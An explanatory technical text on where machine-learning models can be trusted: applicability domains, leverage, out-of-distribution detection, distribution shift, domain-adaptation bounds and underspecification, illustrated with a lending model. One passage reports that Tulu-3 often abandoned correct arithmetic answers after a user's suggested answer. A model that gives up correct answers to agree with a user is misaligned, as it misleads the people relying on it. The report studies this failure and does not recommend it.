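A model can be wrong about inputs that resemble its training data and accurate on inputs outside the range of that data. For example, a model that predicts loan repayment will misjudge many applicants who look just like past customers if repayment depends mostly on job losses that no input records. A formula for the stretch of a spring, fitted to weights of up to one kilogram, may still be accurate at 1.2 kilograms.

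### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists took up this problem early because they use models to estimate whether a compound is toxic without testing it. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule from numbers that describe its structure. The model's applicability domain is the set of molecules for which its developers trust its predictions.

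In 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles for using QSAR models in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible. Under the third principle, a developer has to state which chemicals an accuracy figure covers.

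There are many ways to draw the boundary. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a chemistry software library that includes 11 of them. Some of the main ones are easy to compare on the lending model.

Suppose the lender has 200 past customers. Their income, savings and top-ups average 50, 40 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 20 and a range from 5 to 95. Top-ups no longer equal income exactly, but the two have a correlation of 0.9 and never differ by more than 30 points. Savings are independent of both. Applicant B has an income of 20, savings of 80 and top-ups of 80, so B scores 10 + 24 + 16 = 50 and gets the loan.

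The simplest boundary is a bounding box, which includes any input whose features all lie between their lowest and highest training values. B falls inside the box, but no past customer combined such a low income with such high top-ups, so the data provide little evidence about how to score B. The formula without top-ups (0.7 × income + 0.3 × savings) gives B a score of 38, which leads to a refusal. The two formulas differ by at most 6 points for any past customer and by 12 for B.

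A box can also include parts of a single feature's range that contain almost no data. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process–Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (De, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges for 582 buckling tests of thin spherical shells. The ratio of radius to thickness runs from 10 to 4,346, with an average of 779 and a standard deviation of 651. A shell with a ratio of 4,000 is inside the box but almost five standard deviations above the average.

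A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points, is tighter. It excludes B, because any mixture of past customers also has income and top-ups within 30 points of each other. However, if the data formed a ring, the hull would include the empty centre.

Nearest-neighbour distance handles the ring correctly. B is at least (60 − 30) ÷ √2 ≈ 21 points from every past customer. If 95% of past customers have another customer within 10 points, B is clearly unusual. But one odd or mistaken record makes everything near it look supported, so some versions average the distances to several neighbours.

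Density methods use all the training points. Kernel density estimation places a small bump K on each one and averages them:

density(x) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ).

A low density means that the model had little training data near the input. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (Meng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used density to screen about 5.5 million compounds for surfaces that release electrons with unusual ease or difficulty. Its random forest was trained on 58,332 calculated values. The researchers discarded any surface whose dissimilarity score, based on the negative logarithm of the density, exceeded 0.97, and ran slower physical calculations on the best of the rest. This saves computing time, but a search for extreme materials may miss some real discoveries by excluding unfamiliar surfaces.

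### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression. Let X be a table with one row per training case, each row containing a 1 followed by the p features, and write the new case x in the same form. Then

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the usual assumptions of regression hold, the variance of the fitted prediction at x is the leverage h times the variance of the noise. High leverage therefore means that a different sample of training cases could easily have led to a different prediction. The average leverage of the n training cases is (p + 1) ÷ n, and the usual warning level is three times that, 3(p + 1) ÷ n. With p = 3 features and n = 200 cases, the warning level is 3 × 4 ÷ 200 = 0.06.

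One can calculate B's leverage by hand from an equivalent formula, h = (1 + D²) ÷ n. Here D² is the squared distance from the average customer, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. B's savings are two standard deviations above average and contribute 2² = 4. Income is 1.5 standard deviations below average and top-ups are 1.5 above, so together they contribute

(1.5² + 1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5²) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = 45.

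B's leverage is (1 + 49) ÷ 200 = 0.25, four times the warning level. An applicant with 80 on all three features is just as far from each average, but has a leverage of only 0.037 because high income usually comes with high top-ups.

If top-ups always equalled income, XᵀX would have no inverse and the lender couldn't calculate leverage. Leverage also treats the data as a single cloud around the average. If customers formed two separate groups, a point in the empty space between them would have low leverage.

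### Missing outcomes

All these methods compare inputs, so they can't show why some inputs are missing from the data. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) raises this problem for models that predict whether a drug is safe. Drug developers discard many compounds over safety concerns before testing them fully, and generative AI is now proposing similar ones. Two new molecules may be equally far from the training data, but one may come from an unexplored region and the other from a region that chemists repeatedly abandoned after seeing warning signs.

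Dunn and Beltran divide the gap between a model's measured error and its error in use into three parts:

error in use − measured error = effect of a new context + effect of new candidates + effect of past selection.

The historical data alone can't supply the three values. If a rule removed every compound of some type before anyone measured the outcome, reweighting the other compounds can't recover what the removed compounds' outcomes would have been. Methods that guarantee a certain share of correct answers on average don't solve this either, because performance can still be worse in a group with few recorded outcomes.

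Lenders have the same difficulty, since they see repayments only from people they approved. If a lender has always refused applicants without a permanent address, it has no evidence about whether they would repay, even if their incomes and savings match those of past customers.

### The area of applicability of a map

Environmental scientists train models on measurements from a few places and then use them to map soil, vegetation or wildlife across a whole continent. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020 preprint, published 2021) proposes a way to mark where such a map is reliable. It defines the area of applicability as the area where the model's average error matches its cross-validation error, which is measured by splitting the data into parts, called folds, and predicting each fold with a model trained on the others.

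The method first scales each feature by its standard deviation and multiplies it by its importance to the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index for every location:

dissimilarity index = weighted distance to the nearest training point ÷ average weighted distance between training points.

To set the threshold, it calculates the index for each training point, using the nearest point in a different fold. These values measure how far each point was from the training data when it was held out in cross-validation. Locations whose index is above the 95th percentile of these values fall outside the area. According to *waywiser* (2023), the 2021 paper sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

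Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations in which the true values were known. They created 81 patterns across Europe from climate variables and drew three random samples from each pattern at each of four sizes: 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. At this threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one example, where the cross-validation error was 0.08, the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The spread of predictions among the trees of the random forest, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the true errors.

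These conditions were favourable because climate fully determined the invented patterns. When the features predict the outcome poorly, dissimilarity explains less of the error. The model's error may also be small at a location outside the area, but nobody has evidence that it is.

The weighting makes the index specific to a model, so it can understate how unfamiliar an input is in features the model uses little or not at all. Shuffling income, savings and top-ups raised the lending model's error by 200, 72 and 32, so their relative weights are 1, 0.36 and 0.16. If a past customer matches B except for top-ups of 50, the 30-point difference is 1.5 standard deviations but counts as only 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24. Under the formula that ignores top-ups, it counts as zero. If people with low incomes and high phone bills often fail to repay, the index would miss that danger.

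Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the weighting has no formal statistical justification and that relying on the single nearest point can mislead. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance, which shows whether a location's support comes from one measurement or many.

The threshold also depends on how one forms the folds. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) studied this in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, using simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin. They placed the training points at random, with some areas missing, in clusters, or entirely outside the region to be mapped, and repeated each design 100 times. Random folds overestimated the model's accuracy when the points were clustered, because each test point had a close neighbour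 in the training data. Folds made of separate geographic blocks underestimated it when the points were spread out.

Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing cross-validation folds so that the distances between held-out and training points match those between the places on the map and the training points. This gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for a new region, where every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error. The estimates were closer to the true error when they counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. The follow-up therefore supports using the area of applicability to limit where an accuracy figure applies, but not to obtain a figure for unfamiliar places.

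### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a neural network

Distances between raw pixels mean little, so detectors for neural networks use the network's activations or outputs. An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and flags it as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. Three kinds of score are common:

- Confidence is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class.
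- The energy score is log(Σ e^logit), where the sum runs over the logits of all the classes. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Mahalanobis distance uses the activations z from a late layer. For each class c with average activations μ_c, one calculates (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c), where Σ describes how the activations vary together, and takes the smallest result. With one class, this is the D² in the formula for leverage.

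Two images can have the same confidence but different energy scores. If an image has logits of 5, 1 and 0, the network's confidence is 97.6% and the energy score is 5.0. If another image's logits are each 4 lower, the confidence is still 97.6% but the energy score is 1.0. Both scores depend only on the logits, so, as *CORE* (2026) points out, they miss any unfamiliar image that produces logits like those of a familiar one.

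Researchers test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and usually report two numbers. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random familiar input a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

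*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) presents a difficult test of this kind. ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and some of its labels are wrong. The researchers examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier review had not assigned to any class. They found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". They tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

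If 50 of 1,000 inputs were this hard to recognise as unfamiliar, the detector would accept about 32 of them. It would flag the other 18 and about 48 familiar images, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false. The test is deliberately hard because it uses images that people had already mistaken for members of the 1,000 classes. On another recent benchmark, NINCO, the lowest FPR@95 was 3.8 times smaller.

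A mistake in building the test can also make a good detector look useless. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. Memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, were in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

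A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one image network, trained in different ways, using 21 detectors. As accuracy on familiar images increased, average detection performance first improved and then got worse.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

Learning theory gives one reason to expect difficulty in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Such detection is learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends results from 2022 showing that this is impossible in several settings.

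Inputs from two populations can overlap. For example, if the lender starts to receive applications from another country, someone with an income of 50, savings of 40 and top-ups of 50 could come from either country. The best way to classify such a person depends on how common these values are abroad, which the lender can't learn from its own data.

Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach positive results in several of these cases by letting the amount of data required depend on the distributions involved. These results are less useful to developers who don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect, because they can't tell when they have enough data.

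Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on confidence or distance don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether its activations are unusual. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane.

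To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, on which it was 95% accurate. When they showed it dogs, the activations almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence also failed on familiar images. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure about them, and detectors could barely separate them from unfamiliar images (AUROC of about 0.6).

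*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that supervised training on data from a single domain discards the information that identifies the domain. For example, a network trained only on chest X-rays does not need to represent what distinguishes X-rays from other images.

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved most detection scores, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
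- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the later surprises resembled the examples in that class.
- Measuring disagreement among several plausible models worked less well as the training data grew, because the models came to agree even about unfamiliar inputs.
- A generative model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. This doesn't show whether the input is more probable under some other distribution.

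Larger models trained on more varied data did better. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations from the largest model they tried, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. But even this classifier's AUROC on a hard benchmark was more than 5 points short of perfect, and no other detector that uses the same activations could be expected to close that gap.

Later work offers a partial, indirect reply. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested detectors on 59 combinations of pretrained model and task. They used the models' activations without class labels or further training. Detection improved with better models, and the choice between a simple distance and a more elaborate score then mattered very little. With the vision model DINOv3-L,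 they separated two similar image collections with an AUROC of 94.3%.

DINOv3 learned from a huge variety of images without class labels, which encouraged it to represent differences that a classifier of cats and dogs could ignore. This avoids part of the objection, but fine distinctions remain a problem, since the 64.4% that Rozumnyi and colleagues reported also came from a DINOv3 model. Balachandran agrees with Li and colleagues. In 19 correctly built tests, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs recognised them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without such examples did not match it.

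Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would show only whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the model's answer is right. Li and colleagues count it as a failure that a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs did not distinguish it from another, SNLI (FPR@95 above 95%). But SNLI poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may be right about many of its pairs. Catching wrong answers requires a detector built for that purpose. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs were worse at predicting errors.

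### A domain for a language model

A language model accepts any text, so the condition about outputs excludes nothing. Support is hard to establish because the training data are vast and usually secret. Even with full access, it isn't clear which texts count as similar to a new question. For most users, a domain of validity has to be a list of tasks and conditions for which someone has measured the model's accuracy.

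Topic alone is too coarse a description of the inputs on which a model is valid. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Tulu-3 usually gave up correct arithmetic answers after the remark "I think the answer is X", but hardly ever if it reasoned first, so whether arithmetic was within its domain depended on how it was asked. The description therefore has to include how users phrase their requests and whether the model reasons first. The source of a hint also changed how openly models reasoned about it, so for models with tools, the description should include where their information comes from.

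A developer can measure this by asking each question in several wordings and reporting two results:

average accuracy = (right answers) ÷ (questions × wordings),

accuracy in every wording = (questions answered correctly in all wordings) ÷ (questions).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded four ways, and gets 360 of the 400 answers right, an average accuracy of 90%. If the 40 errors fall on 25 different questions, the model answers only 75% of the questions correctly in every wording. The 75% figure is more relevant to a user who will ask once and can't choose the wording that happens to work, although it covers only the wordings the developer tried.

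Detectors can help keep a model within the tested range. Barkley and colleagues fit a detector to the activations of prompts from the intended use, so it can flag a different kind of request before the model starts to write. The check adds 5.4 milliseconds for the language model Qwen3-4B. But a short remark such as "I think the answer is X" hardly changes what a prompt is about, so a detector of unfamiliar topics would probably let it through. Some models also decline questions they can't answer, but that depends on how well their confidence tracks their accuracy.

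### Limits set in advance

Engineers of automated vehicles first decide where the system will operate, then gather the data and tests to cover those conditions. SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineering, calls the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function its operational design domain. They can include types of road, places, times of day, weather and traffic. A driverless taxi might be designed only for mapped city streets, below a certain speed and without snow. If snow begins to fall, the most automated systems have to bring the car to a safe stop themselves, while others hand control to a driver.

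Aviation has long set limits of this kind, such as maximum speeds and altitudes for each aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also uses the term "operational design domain" in its guidance on machine learning, where it applies to the individual component that contains the model, such as a camera system that recognises runways. Developers have to show that their data cover the domain, and to monitor in operation whether the inputs stay inside it.

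A lender could write a similar specification:

- The applicant is an adult resident of the country where the lender collected its data.
- The applicant has a prepaid phone.
- Income and top-ups differ by no more than 30 points.
- A loan officer decides all other cases.

This would send applicant B to the loan officer, along with the customers with phone contracts whom the model often wrongly refused. The software can check each condition before it returns a score, unlike an entry for out-of-scope uses on a model card. Methods that prove a model's output is constant in a small region around one input can't replace such a specification, because the output may be wrong throughout that region.

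The list can include only the conditions that someone knew mattered. No one could exclude phone contracts, for example, until someone noticed they were a problem. Some conditions are also hard to check for a single applicant. A recession can change who repays even while every income, savings balance and phone bill stays within its permitted range.

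## How a model behaves when the data change

An advertising campaign can change who applies for a loan without changing how reliably similar people repay, whereas a recession changes repayment too. Both cause distribution shifts, but a lender could predict only the campaign's effect from its old records.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the inputs and y for the outcome, here repayment or default. The distribution of the data factors in two ways:

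P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome for people with inputs x. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The lender advertises to self-employed people, who become a larger share of applicants. Anyone with given inputs is as likely to repay as before.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A rival with better credit records attracts half of the applicants who would have repaid, whatever their income, savings and top-ups. If 10 applicants in 100 used to default, 10 in 55 now do, or 18%. The defaulters look just like earlier defaulters.
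- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. In a recession, people with the same income, savings and top-ups default more often.

The categories overlap. In the label-shift example, the odds of default double for every applicant, so P(y | x) changes too. Because the odds change by the same factor for everyone, a score that ranked applicants correctly by risk still does, although a fixed cut-off now approves more applicants who default. Real shifts often combine categories, and a scoring rule can itself cause a shift once applicants learn what raises their score.

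### Predicting the new error from old records

Suppose the lender also records how applicants earn their living. In the past, 80% were salaried and the model was wrong about 5% of them. The other 20% were self-employed and the model was wrong about 20% of them. Its overall error was

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

After the campaign, 40% of applicants are salaried and 60% are self-employed. If the error within each group stays the same, the overall error becomes

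0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

Importance weighting produces this figure from the old test set, without any new outcomes. Each old case gets a weight that reflects how much more common such cases have become:

weight(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x).

Salaried applicants get a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and self-employed applicants get a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. A test set of 1,000 old cases contains 40 errors in each group, so the estimated error rate on the new data is (40 × 0.5 + 40 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 14%.

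With many inputs, there are too many combinations to count, so a common alternative is to mix equal numbers of old and new applicants and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an applicant a probability p of being new, the weight is p ÷ (1 − p). For a self-employed applicant, p is 0.75, so the weight is again 3.

The estimate is less precise than an ordinary one because the 200 self-employed cases now carry 60% of the total weight. The 1,000 weighted cases are only about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't help with a group that is missing from the old records, such as customers with phone contracts, because the formula would divide by zero.

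The method cannot account for concept shift, because its weights depend only on the inputs. If a recession raises the error among self-employed applicants to 35%, the true overall error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 35% = 23%. The weighted estimate is still 14%, and the lender would not find out until the loans came due.

### A bound on the new error

Shen's question was about guarantees. A well-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a class of models that choose between two answers, such as approval and refusal. For every model in the class,

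new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The full version adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as one collects more inputs. The other terms are:

- Old error: the model's error on the distribution it learned from, which a test set estimates.
- Divergence: take any two models in the class and compare how often they disagree on old inputs and on new ones. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. Estimating it takes inputs but no outcomes.
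- λ (lambda): the smallest combined error, old plus new, that any single model in the class achieves. It is small only if one model could do well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the smallest combined error on the old and new data. On the new data, the lender's model can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old by at most half the divergence. On the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

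In the lending example, two models that disagree about exactly the self-employed applicants disagree on 20% of old cases and 60% of new ones. If only the mix of the two groups has changed, no pair of models shows a larger difference, so half the divergence is 40 percentage points. The bound on the new error is then 8% + 40% + λ. The lender's own model has a combined error of 8% + 14% = 22%, so λ is at most 22%. The bound is therefore between 48% and 70%, which is correct but of little use to the lender because the actual new error is 14%.

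The classifier that supplies the weights can also estimate the divergence, which is

2 × (1 − share of old inputs it calls new − share of new inputs it calls old).

A classifier that labels every self-employed applicant as new gives 2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, the same 40 points. For most classes of models, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it.

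Measuring λ requires outcomes from the new data. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) both note that such bounds commonly include a term like this, which can't be estimated. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the same labelling rule holds for old and new data and belongs to the class. But this assumption rules out concept shift. If a recession increases the error without changing the inputs, the divergence is zero and λ must account for the entire increase.

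### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models from the same class with the same error on the old data get the same bound, however differently they work, but they can diverge widely in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The lender's pipeline was underspecified when top-ups always equalled income, because the formulas with and without top-ups had the same test accuracy but scored phone-contract customers differently.

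Forecasting an epidemic has the same difficulty. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early data determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and less than 5% under the second. Which pair a training run settles on depends on where its search starts.

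D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from a shared starting point. They tested both classifiers on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across copies.

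| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Any two copies were equally accurate on ordinary images but gave different answers on 16% of them, and on 51% of ObjectNet images.

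Shortcuts also varied with the seed. In 100 versions of the language model BERT that worked out which person a pronoun referred to, test accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Ten models for detecting eye disease, trained identically except for their seeds, also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set.

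In the asthma case, the shortcut really did improve predictions on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model for that distribution had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not help. When a pipeline is underspecified, however, a better model may already exist among those with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for it with stress tests, such as accuracy by subgroup, paired examples and deliberately shifted test sets. The tests work only if the developer knows which shifts to test.

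### Whether old accuracy predicts new accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) suggested that ordinary test accuracy was a better guide to accuracy on shifted data than theory implied. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on the old data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost on a straight line once they rescaled both axes to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a careful recreation of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation.

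Some of the shifts came from WILDS, a benchmark of changes that occur in real applications. One of its datasets, FMoW, has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and scores a model on the region of the world where it performs worst. The line explained 98.4% of the variation on FMoW. Another dataset, iWildCam, tests whether models can identify animals in photographs from camera traps at new locations. There, the line explained 88% of the variation for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for those trained from scratch.

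The line predicts which models will do better on shifted data, but accuracy there was usually lower, and estimating the line requires some labelled new data. The line is also compatible with the ResNet-50 results, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose test accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies that differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. A developer choosing among models with nearly equal test scores is in the second situation.

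Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In the WILDS dataset Camelyon17, models predict whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and uses different staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

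Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. Wrong labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, are both common in practice, and together they are enough to cause this. A model has to use irrelevant details to fit the wrong labels, so its accuracy falls when those details change.

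A sepsis warning system sold by the American health software company Epic performed much worse after deployment at the University of Michigan than in the company's own evaluation. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays there. At the alert threshold they examined, the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two evaluations defined and timed sepsis rather than from a shift in patients, but the local figure is still the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts.

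### Noticing a shift without outcomes

Michigan's researchers knew which patients had developed sepsis, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. Until then, it has to look for signs of trouble in the inputs, scores or explanations.

The simplest check compares each input's old and new distributions. It misses changes in how inputs combine, and it flags changes in inputs that the model ignores. Comparing the distributions of scores avoids the second problem but can miss changes that cancel out. If average income falls by 6 points and average savings rise by 10, the lender's average score changes by 0.5 × (−6) + 0.3 × 10 = 0.

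*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares Shapley values instead. In the last example, the average attribution falls by 3 for income and rises by 3 for savings, so the change is visible. The paper's detector computes Shapley values for held-out old cases and for new ones, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model is using its inputs much as before. Otherwise, the classifier's weights show which features account for the difference.

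In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues used a model that had learned to predict the product of two inputs. They raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing either input's own distribution. With 50,000 samples, tests on each input separately detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the Shapley values did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). In another experiment, they shifted an input that the model didn't use. The test on the inputs detected the shift, while the test on the Shapley values correctly did not.

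They also trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from across the United States. The detector found the largest change in Puerto Rico and traced it mainly to citizenship status.

The method would work less well for the lending model. If top-ups stopped following income but every average stayed the same, the average Shapley values would stay the same too. Mougan and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can't separate two groups with equal averages. The lender would do better to watch the spread of its scores, which would narrow.

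Comparing inputs, scores or explanations cannot detect concept shift on its own, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. All three could look normal during a recession while defaults doubled. The lender's best protection is to collect outcomes early, such as by tracking first missed payments.

Some shifts are hard to detect even when the inputs change. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert whenever a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Two elaborate detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow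 object in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones researchers designed the detectors to catch.

### Reading a model's rule from its attention

The CoinRun agent could have learned either "reach the coin" or "go right", and its training favored neither. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internals on familiar data can reveal which of two such rules it will follow on unseen data.

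They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: accept a string if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second, because two of its first three brackets are closing. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training, so every training example satisfied both rules or neither. They tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied exactly one rule. The models had one, two or three layers and differed in width, random seed, order of training data and weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.

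Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently on the new ones. Sixty-six accepted all of them, as the equal-count rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90%, close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 simply accepted strings that began with an opening bracket, a crude rule that they did not follow on familiar data. A different seed or data order alone could change the share of rejections by more than 90 percentage points.

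To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined the attention heads, the components that control how much information a Transformer takes from each position in its input. At the end of a string, some heads separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions by consistently giving one group more attention. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

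No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. Checking for this head would miss some models, since only 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had one.

Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on held-out models and compared it with two alternatives. One used general statistics about attention, such as how concentrated it was, and the other used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives each method's AUROC.

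| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If we already know how models with the same settings behave, looking inside a model adds less than the first result suggests. Attention becomes useful when the settings are new.

### Why ablation gave a different verdict

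Researchers usually test how much an attention head matters by ablating it. Li and colleagues ablated every head by making it spread its attention evenly over the string, which erased the hierarchical patterns. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so by this test the patterns hardly mattered.

Ablating the heads had large effects on the new strings, and the direction depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Ablating them made models follow the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if closing brackets still outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Ablating them made models follow the nesting rule more, so these heads worked against the rule even though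 their presence was a sign that a model followed it. Ablating one head at a time, or substituting its average attention pattern, gave the same result.

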